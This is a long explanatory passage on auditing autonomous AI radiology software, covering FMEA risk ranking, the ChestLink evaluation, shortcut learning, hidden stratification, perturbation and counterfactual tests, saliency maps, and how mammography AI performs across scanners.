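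The invented table has the same weakness. If the team rated the severity of the badly framed X-ray 8 instead of 7, its number would rise to 448 and it would rank above the nodule. Cut-offs are just as arbitrary. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies from children's hospitals, lists one study that treated numbers above 150 as high-risk and another that set the cut-off at 212.5. The misfiled result, at 162, would be high-risk under the first cut-off but not the second.

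In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) agree that the number is arbitrary. They warn against reading it as a measure of safety or basing a threshold for acceptable risk on it, and use it only to decide which risks to examine first. This answers the complaint about cut-offs well, but is a weaker answer to the complaint about multiplication, because the order of the list also depends on the multiplication.

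A failure that rates at least as high as another on all three scales, and higher on at least one, ranks above it however the team spaces the scales. In the autonomous service, the nodule therefore ranks above the misfiled result. This rule can't order the nodule and the badly framed X-ray, because one is more severe and the other more frequent. The team has to argue about which matters more, and that discussion is probably more useful than the difference between 405 and 392.

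Failures that nobody thinks of are a more serious problem. Shebl and colleagues compared the English teams' lists, which covered the use of two antibiotics, with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of kinds the teams had not listed, and 7 of those were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. A consultant who reviewed the lists also pointed out that they left out allergy checks. The sample is small, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong, but these teams were analysing a routine they performed every week. A radiology department that has never used autonomous software has less experience, so its list will presumably have more gaps. Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA helps a team to map and understand a process, but that hospitals shouldn't rely on its results alone to set priorities.

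### Six places where a failure can start

Classifying failures by type makes gaps in the list easier to see, because a team can check whether it has considered every type at each step. For an autonomous service, a practical approach is to sort failures by where they start.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image is defective or altered before the network receives it | The bottom of the lungs is outside the picture |
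| Perception | The network gives a suitable image the wrong score | A nodule behind the heart scores as harmless |
| Scope | The software processes an examination it was not meant for | A child's X-ray goes to software intended for adults |
| Threshold | The network ranks scans well, but the operating point is wrong for the site | A new scanner lowers every score |
| Integration | The result is right but goes to the wrong place, or nowhere | A normal report lands on another patient's X-ray |
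| Use | People rely on the result for something it can't support | A doctor takes a normal X-ray as proof that a patient coughing blood has no cancer |

Different types of failure need different fixes. Retraining the network may fix a failure of perception, and adjusting a badly placed threshold may fix the errors it causes, but neither will fix a misfiled report.

An auditor can rarely tell the type of failure from a single miss. A nodule that scores just below the threshold could be a failure of perception or of the threshold, and the auditor would need the scores of many other scans from the same machine to tell which. Some failures belong to two types. If the archive sends the AI a child's X-ray because somebody set up the forwarding rule wrongly, the failure started in integration and became one of scope. It is usually best to fix such a failure where it started.

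Radiologists' errors are a poor guide to the perceptual errors an AI will make. Liu and colleagues attribute 60–70% of radiologists' errors to perception. Causes include subtle findings, an incomplete search of the image, and a tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality. A network processes the whole image every time, so it doesn't make the last two mistakes. However, it may fail on images that doctors find easy, so a network and a radiologist with the same error rate can miss abnormalities in quite different patients.

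### From a list to a test

The *medical algorithmic audit* that Liu and colleagues propose includes an FMEA and then tests the software. They adapted it from a framework for auditing AI systems of any kind. Developers can carry it out, and so can hospitals without access to the software's code. Liu and colleagues count any inaccurate output as an error, as well as any correct output that clearly rests on faulty reasoning, since the same reasoning is likely to produce inaccurate outputs later.

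In the *scoping* stage, auditors write down what the software is for, what it should improve, and which outcomes must never happen. In the *mapping* stage, they find the people and data they need and carry out the FMEA, covering both the software and the care around it. In the *artefact collection* stage, they gather descriptions of the datasets, a diagram of how images travel to the network, the results of earlier evaluations, and, if possible, the software itself. Liu and colleagues give the training images low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on them and still do badly in a hospital. Being able to submit new images and receive the outputs is nearly as useful to an auditor as having the code.

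*Testing* has three parts:

- In exploratory error analysis, a reviewer looks at every known error for something the cases have in common, and for errors that no expert would make.
- In subgroup testing, auditors compare error rates between kinds of patient, such as age groups, and between kinds of case that the FMEA marked as risky, such as one type of nodule or one scanner. Any new group that the error analysis suggests joins the comparison.
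- In adversarial testing, auditors alter images or collect unusually difficult ones to see what makes the software fail. For an autonomous product, they might crop the lungs further and further until the software stopped rejecting the picture or began to clear disease.

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues carried out such an audit on a research model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model was not autonomous software. On 400 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of them with fractures, its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It made ten errors (2.5%).

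A radiologist reviewed all ten and noticed that unusual bones kept appearing. The team then labelled every hip in the 400 X-rays that had a severe deformity or the abnormal bone texture of Paget's disease, a disorder of bone renewal. There were six, and the model had been wrong on half of them. It had also missed a fracture whose pieces had moved well out of place, a case that doctors would find simple. The subgroups the team had chosen in advance, by age, sex and fracture type, had shown nothing clearly unusual.

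Three errors in six cases gives only a very rough estimate of the error rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings aren't statistically reliable and say the purpose is to discover possible weaknesses. That seems right, as long as someone then collects enough cases to check them. An audit that finds no errors in six patients is equally weak evidence that the AI is safe for patients like them.

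The same model also had a threshold failure, like the one the imaginary scanner caused. On 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, its AUC was still 0.980, but its sensitivity at the original threshold of 0.62 fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. It missed 10 of 40 fractures, more than chance would explain. To catch more than 95% of them, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They judged that the model would have been unusable there at its original threshold.

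Study design can also limit a model's scope in ways that are easy to miss. Before training or testing, the researchers openly excluded every hip with a metal implant, 27% of the Adelaide hips. Helper networks can pick out these cases automatically, but a hospital that used the model on all its hip X-rays would depend on those networks working. The 2.5% error rate doesn't cover what happens when they fail.

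The hip auditors simplified the FMEA ratings by scoring severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 and dropping detectability. Most failures would have been hard to notice in the existing workflow, so they would all have received the same detectability score. The same is likely to be true of an autonomous service. Dropping detectability and using shorter scales makes the list coarser, because multiplying two scores from 1 to 4 can give only nine different results. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (2015), a comparison of two ranking methods, also found that a simplified method separated failures less finely than the traditional one, though it could still be useful to organisations without much expertise.

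In the *reflection* stage, auditors decide what to do about the results. A developer can retrain the network, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital can't change the network, but it can bring back human readers for some or all patients, or stop using the software. For the hip model, the proposed response was to watch the deformed hips more closely and perhaps exclude them. Exclusion only works if someone can recognise those patients before the software reports. A hospital can easily exclude children using the age on the request form, but it would struggle to exclude people with undiagnosed Paget's disease. Liu and colleagues add that excluding groups on whom the software does badly may leave them with worse care than everyone else.

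They also suggest *hard stops*, minimum levels of performance agreed in advance, below which the hospital withdraws the software at once. These spare the staff a difficult argument during an incident. However, they require someone to measure the software's performance, which is hard to do because hospitals don't routinely establish the true diagnosis for every patient. In the *post-audit* stage, the auditors write a summary report and plan the next audit.

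Liu and colleagues don't specify who should do this work. It requires clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools don't teach together, and few hospital staff have all three.

### ChestLink in Birmingham

University Hospital Birmingham has an audit lead, the radiologist Aditya Kale. His team evaluated ChestLink on X-rays from 2018, so its results had no effect on anyone's care. *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025) reports the evaluation. Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, two of the people who devised the algorithmic audit, co-wrote the paper.

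ChestLink cleared 14,820 of the 141,597 X-rays within its scope, or 10.5%. Of those clearances, 593 (4.0%) conflicted with the original hospital reports. Kale said in an interview on Oxipit's website that the hospital had taken nearly 200,000 chest X-rays that year. About three in ten therefore fell outside the software's scope, and it could have reported about 7.5% of all the chest X-rays.

Kale said the rate dropped from 4% to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the disagreements. The 1% is presumably a share of cleared X-rays, as the 4% is, although Kale described it as the share of cases that should count as abnormal that ChestLink missed. As a share of cleared X-rays, 1% would be about 150 misses. Just over 63,000 of the X-rays were normal, leaving some 78,000 abnormal ones, of which ChestLink would have missed only about 0.2%. That figure is low partly because the software cleared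 so few X-rays.

Sonam Vadera, a medical student on the team, presented another analysis at the RSNA's meeting in December 2024. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, it covered 82,761 inpatient and outpatient reports, of which a language-processing program classified 37,048 as normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, but clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of them (4.3%), 15 of which the team judged clinically significant. AuntMinnie writes that the clinicians considered all 9,821 normal, which can't be quite right if the 426 are among them, but the discrepancy hardly changes the rates.

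| | Larger analysis | Smaller analysis |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 141,597 | 82,761 |
| Cleared by ChestLink | 14,820 (10.5%) | 9,821 (11.9%) |
| Cleared X-rays that the original report called abnormal | 593 (4.0%) | 426 (4.3%) |
| After review | about 1% of cleared X-rays abnormal | 15 (0.15%) clinically significant |

The team hasn't publicly explained the difference of nearly 59,000 X-rays and doesn't seem to have published a full paper. The smaller analysis may have left out reports that the language program couldn't classify. If so, it may have lost the vaguely worded ones, where disagreements are probably most common. The two analyses found similar rates, which is mildly reassuring on that point. The gap between 1% and 0.15% is easier to understand, since many abnormalities don't matter to the patient.

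Fifteen significant misses in 9,821 automatic reports is about one in 650. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be between one in 400 and one in 1,170. The count may also be too low, because the reviewers checked only the X-rays on which ChestLink and the original reports disagreed. The two agreed on about 9,400 cleared X-rays, and if 0.2% of those contained something important, the number of significant misses would more than double.

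Even so, results from the evaluation can replace a guess in the FMEA. If the 15 misses came from a year's work, they happened more than once a month, which would rate at least 8 for occurrence on the English teams' scale. The invented nodule row assumed a 5, but the 15 misses may include other diseases. Kale doubted that such figures would be the same in a city like Glasgow, where patients and working practices differ. He also thought full deployment in Birmingham was premature and first wanted a period in "shadow mode", in effect a silent trial.

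## Experiments that show which image features a model relies on

Kale's team in Birmingham could count the abnormal X-rays that ChestLink cleared, but they couldn't tell from the count which features of the images produced the low scores. Predicting the count for Glasgow requires knowing those features. Scores that depend on the signs of disease should remain reliable at any hospital whose scans show those signs clearly. If the scores depend partly on something else, such as the lettering in a corner of the image, they remain reliable only where that lettering is associated with the same kind of patient.

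*Shortcut learning* means that a network's scores come to depend on a cue that accompanies a disease in the training data but not elsewhere. The standard example is a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Hospitals take many of their pneumothorax X-rays after inserting the drain, so archived images often show both. The tube is also easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Training adjusts the network's scores to match the labels, and detecting tubes improves the match. The trained network could do well on the archive but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and has no tube.

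The experiments below tested research networks, mostly trained on public collections of chest X-rays, rather than certified autonomous products. They therefore show which failures are possible, but not how often ChestLink or Vara's software fails.

### Pneumonia scores that depended on the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital near Washington, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new X-rays from the same source and on X-rays from elsewhere, including hospitals in Indiana.

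| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops were larger than chance would explain. The other two were in the Indiana data, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real drop there could easily have been missed.

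The network's AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set was higher than its AUC on the NIH X-rays alone (0.733) or Mount Sinai's alone (0.805). Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%). As a result, about three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a program that only recognises the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

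To test this explanation directly, the researchers assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, the AUCs were 0.849 and 0.683. Because the researchers controlled the imbalance, this experiment is much better evidence of a shortcut than the drops in the table.

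Developers often pool data from several hospitals to make a network more robust, but these results show that pooling can do the opposite when the hospitals have different disease rates. Pooling can also inflate the AUC measured in testing, so a buyer should ask the vendor for the AUC at each hospital as well as the pooled figure.

### What a test at an outside hospital leaves open

To test a network at an outside hospital, researchers keep the network and its threshold unchanged, run it on scans from a hospital that contributed nothing to training, and compare the error rates. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this with networks they built like several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones from the NIH, so every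 difference between the sources, such as cropping or lettering, coincided with the disease.

The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the team counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a patient can have a positive laboratory test and clear lungs, which could have made the Spanish positives harder to identify.

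Few outside tests rule out other explanations so carefully. A drop in performance could come from a different scanner, subtler disease or different labels. Results can also improve at an outside hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on NIH X-rays. Its average AUC for ten findings rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 on X-rays from Hanoi. They suspect the labels were cleaner in Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on them, than at the NIH, where a program extracted them from written reports.

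A good result at another hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both of their datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered the chest from the front or the back. COVID-positive patients were also positioned differently from COVID-negative patients, in the same way in both datasets. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

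A shortcut that helps the software today can stop helping when radiographers change how they position patients, even if the disease and the software stay the same. A hospital may therefore care why the software works, unless it only wants to know its current miss rate.

### Predicting the hospital from the picture

To measure how much information a scan contains about where it came from, researchers also train a second classifier to identify the hospital. The classifier uses either the image or its *embedding*, the list of numbers into which a network condenses the image before calculating a score.

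Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the hospital from the X-ray image, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were a strong clue, but covering them would leave most of the others. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

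Another classifier separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so even a network that one hospital trains for its own use could learn to predict pneumonia from these differences between the departments' images.

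Recent *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks, retain the same kind of information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier given only the embeddings of chest X-rays identified the correct scanner manufacturer out of 15 in 86% of cases and the correct institution out of 37 in 47% of cases. Random guessing would identify the correct institution less than 3% of the time.

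Scans can reveal which hospital they came from before any network processes them, so predicting the site from a network's embeddings doesn't show that the network learned to recognise hospitals. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) demonstrates this with brain MRI scans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the embeddings of a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans predicted the site with a score of 0.948. The same network with random, untrained settings scored 0.956, and the raw scan, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, scored 0.95. Rahbar recommends that researchers always report both controls, the untrained network and the shrunken raw scan.

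If a model can predict the site from an image, a shortcut is available. To show that a disease score depends on that shortcut, researchers have to change the site cue in the image and see whether the score changes, or vary the disease rates between sites, as Zech's team did.

### Splitting a disease into subtypes

A network can also perform well on average but fail on one kind of case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this *hidden stratification*, meaning that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually different groups that nobody has labelled separately.

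A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-ray collection and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. After the team labelled the drains, they found that the AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are mostly untreated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. An autonomous product with this weakness could pass a test on old X-rays and still miss the condition in the patients in most danger.

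The average AUC hides more of the problem when more of the pneumothorax patients have drains. The paper puts that share at 80%, but the three AUCs imply about 60% if patients with and without drains were compared against the same X-rays without pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tabulates later labels for the NIH test set, which give 63%. In an emergency department where almost no new patient has a drain, the relevant AUC would be close to 0.77.

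Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups:

- In *schema completion*, experts list the subtypes in advance and label the test scans accordingly. For a hip-fracture network with a sensitivity of 98.1%, this revealed a sensitivity of 90.0% for subtle fractures. The method can't find a subtype that nobody thought to list.
- *Error auditing* is the search for patterns in the mistakes that also forms part of the algorithmic audit. A rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to emerge.
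- In *clustering*, a program groups the scans by their embeddings and compares the groups' error rates. It worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the scans in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of arms and hands it hardly separated the known subtypes at all.

Automatic searches have since improved. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes one that again identified the chest drain, in two image collections. Balancing the data for drains removed a significant performance gap between men and women. Searches may still miss failures that come from the scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that hospital records don't describe such properties of the image, and that training encourages networks to drop them from the embeddings. Networks don't seem to drop them completely, though,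 since embeddings can still be used to predict the scanner's manufacturer.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and written reports together, also have this problem. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier test of six such models in which all six did better on X-rays with drains. In their own experiment, they trained a simple classifier on top of the fixed image network of one of these models, MedCLIP. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without.

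That gap is much smaller than the one between 0.94 and 0.77, but the shortcut may not have weakened. Pedersen's team appears to have compared patients with drains only to other patients with drains. When every patient in a comparison has a drain, detecting drains can't help rank them, so a network could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. The drain labels are also doubtful. A program labeled 46% of the test X-rays without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems far too many, and three of the five images the team inspected had a visible drain despite the label "no drain".

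*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical vision-language model with good average accuracy can also perform poorly on an entire diagnosis.

### Hiding parts of the picture

A network should not be able to diagnose lung disease from an X-ray in which the lungs are hidden. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They used existing outlines of the lungs to make four altered versions of each X-ray. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle, and the other two hid everything outside the outline or the rectangle. The researchers trained networks on each version and on the full X-rays, and tested every network on every version.

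Networks trained on X-rays with the rectangle containing the lungs removed still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Predictions based only on the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the beam reached 0.72 and 0.60, respectively. A radiology resident with five years' experience found 2 of the 35 instances of disease in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. Networks trained on full images also did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs.

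If a network trained on images with the lungs blacked out still performs well, that shows only that the rest of the image predicts the label in that dataset. Results from networks trained on full images and tested on blacked-out ones are more worrying, because those networks could have learned from the lungs. But their training data contained nothing like a blacked-out lung region, and that alone could change their scores.

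The size and shape of a mask can also reveal information about the diagnosis. In a parallel experiment with photographs of the eye, the team showed only the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for patients with glaucoma and left it unchanged for everyone else, the AUC reached a perfect 1.0. In chest images, a mask that follows the outline of the lungs preserves their shape, and fluid or an enlarged heart can be visible outside it.

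Training on the lungs alone is the natural remedy, but it can make a network less accurate. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), tight masks around the lungs reduced a combined measure of accuracy, and looser masks restored part of it. Removing the background also doesn't guarantee that a network will work in another hospital. The networks that Sourget's team trained only on lungs did badly on NIH X-rays, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.67.

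### Changing the picture by hand

In a *perturbation test*, researchers add noise, blur the image, change its contrast or alter one small area, then compare the model's scores before and after. These tests imitate changes that arise naturally, whereas Guan and colleagues define an adversarial input as one carefully crafted to fool the model.

A hospital could take 200 X-rays with known disease, all of which the autonomous software flags, darken them slightly, and count how many the software now clears. Because each X-ray is compared with a darkened copy of itself, a different mix of patients can't explain the result.

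DeGrave and colleagues used this method to test whether their COVID-19 networks relied on the left and right markers. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one common among negatives lowered them. Pasting anything into an X-ray creates unnatural edges, so they also swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the scores significantly less. In another test, they moved the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they lay in many positive X-rays, and the predicted odds rose again.

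This is direct evidence that the scores depend on the markers and the positioning. It doesn't show how often such a change would turn a flagged scan into a cleared one, because a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

Perturbations are also cruder than real equipment changes. A new detector may alter noise, sharpness and contrast at once, and by different amounts in bone and lung, so a network that tolerates added noise could still fail on it. Failing a perturbation test reveals a real weakness, but passing one is little evidence that the network will handle untested changes.

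### Editing one feature with a generative model

Researchers can make subtler changes with generative models, which produce realistic images. They try to make a *counterfactual* image, which shows how the same patient's scan would look if one thing were different. They then run the diagnostic network on the original and edited scans and compare the scores.

Suppose someone wants to add a pacemaker. In one method that *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes, the program adds noise to the real X-ray and then removes it in small steps. At each step it nudges the picture to reduce

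λ₁ × (evidence that there is no pacemaker) + λ₂ × (difference from the original, pixel by pixel) + λ₃ × (difference from the original in general appearance)

A separate classifier supplies the first term. The researchers choose the weights, the λs. If the first λ is too small, no pacemaker appears, and if it is too large, the rest of the chest changes too.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) applies the idea to scanners. Its model condenses an X-ray into numbers that should describe the patient's anatomy, then changes the scanner type and generates a new image from the same numbers. This method assumes that scanner type and patient characteristics don't influence each other. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, the model might learn to associate signs of illness with that scanner, and changing the scanner type would then change those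 signs too. Comparisons on real examinations from different scanners are therefore still necessary.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one finding at a time to real X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. They then ran four existing research models, two of them foundation models, on the edited images. In all four, adding one finding also changed the scores for other findings. Even in the less affected of the two foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which any sign of serious illness raises every score.

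Two radiologists, one still in training, checked 800 edited X-rays between them. They judged 93% realistic, but they saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so it's hard to know how good that figure is. For the six findings that the team kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the edits. However, edits meant to add a different finding often showed an enlarged heart too. This happened in 92% of the edits for fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% for most other findings, so some of the rise in the scores for enlarged hearts was correct.

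When a patient has several findings, this shortcut may do little harm in software that only has to separate normal scans from abnormal ones, since the extra findings make the software more likely to send the scan to a radiologist. The risk would be greater for a patient with a single small tumour and otherwise healthy lungs, though nobody has shown that this happens in an autonomous product. Trying to correct the shortcut can also introduce errors. When Cooke's team trained a network on edited scans as well as real ones, its AUC improved on most tests, but the network tended to underestimate a finding when another was present, because each edited scan had only one added finding.

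Image-editing experiments are harder to interpret in mammography. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 mammograms from which a model had erased a lesion, mixed with 30 real healthy ones. The two groups received broadly similar ratings, though the edits left some perceptible differences. The researchers did not compare the classifier's predictions on matching pairs because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

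If editing an image changes the model's score, something in the edit caused the change, but it may not be the feature the researcher meant to alter. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can satisfy its instruction and still alter another finding or move a medical device. Changes too faint for a radiologist to notice could also affect the score.

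### Why a plausible heat map proves little

A *saliency map* colours the parts of a scan that contributed most to a network's score. Vendors and researchers often present these maps as a check that software uses the right evidence. The maps can give researchers reason to suspect that it doesn't. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, swapped the markers because their maps had highlighted markers and image edges.

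A map that highlights the lungs is much weaker evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut. Scanner noise covers the whole image, so a shortcut based on it wouldn't show up in any particular place. A map also shows which area the model relies on, but not which property of that area. In the eye photographs, Sourget and colleagues found that the maps highlighted the optic disc, which doctors also examine for glaucoma. The network could have been measuring the disc's overall size, which isn't a sign of the disease.

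Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps help to identify individual mistakes. They trained two networks of different designs on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions in total about whether a finding was present. For each map, the researchers measured how strongly the highlighting was concentrated on the chest, then calculated how often a correctly flagged finding had a more concentrated map than a wrongly flagged one. Chance would give 0.5. For comparison, they did the same with the *margin*, the distance between the score and the threshold. The table gives the results for one of the networks.

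| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless for warning of errors at the two American hospitals and somewhat informative in Hanoi. Combining them with measures of the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, and for this network it made detection worse in Hanoi, because the relation between concentration and correctness had reversed. The maps changed completely when the researchers scrambled the last part of each network, so they reflected something the networks had learned. A finer measure than concentration on the chest might work better, but the most strongly highlighted point fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding only 57.5% of the time at best, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists who marked the same findings.

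The margin may be more useful than the map in autonomous reporting, where nobody would see the map of a cleared scan. Among findings that the networks didn't flag, the margin separated missed findings from absent ones with values between 0.70 and 0.84. A hospital that can re-read only a few cleared scans would probably find more misses among those just below the threshold than in a random sample. It would still need the random sample to catch misses that scored far below the threshold, which might include a collapsed lung in a patient with no drain.

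## The same system on different scanners

Breast screening offers the clearest measurements of how much the scanner affects commercial software. A screening programme takes the same standard pictures of every woman, often on several makes of machine, and cancer registries later record who had cancer. Researchers can run one AI system on thousands of mammograms from each make and compare the error rates. The studies below did this with products sold for use alongside radiologists. They used old mammograms to calculate what would have happened if the software had decided alone, so none tested autonomous reporting in practice.

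### One threshold for three machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 mammograms from six sites of a Swiss screening programme. The software, which radiologists are meant to consult while they read mammograms, gives each examination a score of up to 100. Screening had found 115 of the women's 130 known cancers. The other 15 were *interval cancers*, which come to light between screenings, in this case within a year of the mammogram.

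The researchers chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which was 23 for all the mammograms together. They then repeated the calculation for each machine.

| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips L50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score of all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
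| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| The machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

At the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips mammograms and 7 of the 74 on Siemens mammograms. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 28 on the Philips machines, barely above the threshold, and about 75 on the other two. Differences between the women explain little of this. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening, the average Philips score was still about 10 points lower than the others.

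The software's sensitivity was only 65.7% on the Philips machines, but some routine statistics would have made them look like the best in the programme. The software cleared 95% of their examinations, which would save the most reading time, and 99.8% of those normal results were correct. However, clearing every Philips examination without analysing it would have been correct 99.4% of the time. The overall sensitivity of 83.8% across all three types of machine would not have revealed the problem either.

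Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 caught four more cancers and flagged about 200 more examinations. Raising the other two thresholds removed so many false alarms that the share of examinations flagged across the programme fell from 18.6% to 12.7%. Blum and colleagues still considered the software's performance on the Philips machines poor, and concluded that a programme may have to stop using such software on some devices.

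The evidence for that last conclusion is weak because there were only 35 cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the Philips sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. Chance does not readily explain the gap between Philips and Siemens at the shared threshold, but it could explain the gap that remains at the separate thresholds. Specificity at those thresholds was higher on Philips (92.0%) than on Siemens (87.6%), so the Philips threshold was stricter, and lowering it further would probably have caught more cancers. The study therefore provides strong evidence that Philips scores tended to be low, but only weak evidence that the software was worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue on those images.

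The researchers also measured the sensitivities on the same mammograms they used to choose the thresholds, which tends to inflate the results. But an autonomous product would presumably use a lower threshold than one that weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which would raise its sensitivity. The 65.7% figure is not a forecast of what such a product would miss.

An iCAD executive told the researchers that the company had trained the software on around 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that the training data included too few Philips images, though image processing or the way radiographers position the breast could also be responsible. iCAD had licensed the software for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference. This kind of problem is easy to miss in testing. Blum's team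 points out that Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer*, tested a product only on devices that had also supplied its training data.

Another Swiss site had a machine incompatible with the software until September 2023, and the researchers excluded all 4,256 of its examinations. Incompatibility is the safer failure because an examination the software can't process still goes to a radiologist.

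### A threshold from the wrong machine

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone sets a threshold on an unsuitable sample. They used VAI.B, a Swedish platform for comparing commercial AI systems on old mammograms. Their data included 7,790 examinations from women who developed breast cancer within three years and 38,509 from women who did not, all taken on GE and Philips machines in three regions between 2008 and 2019.

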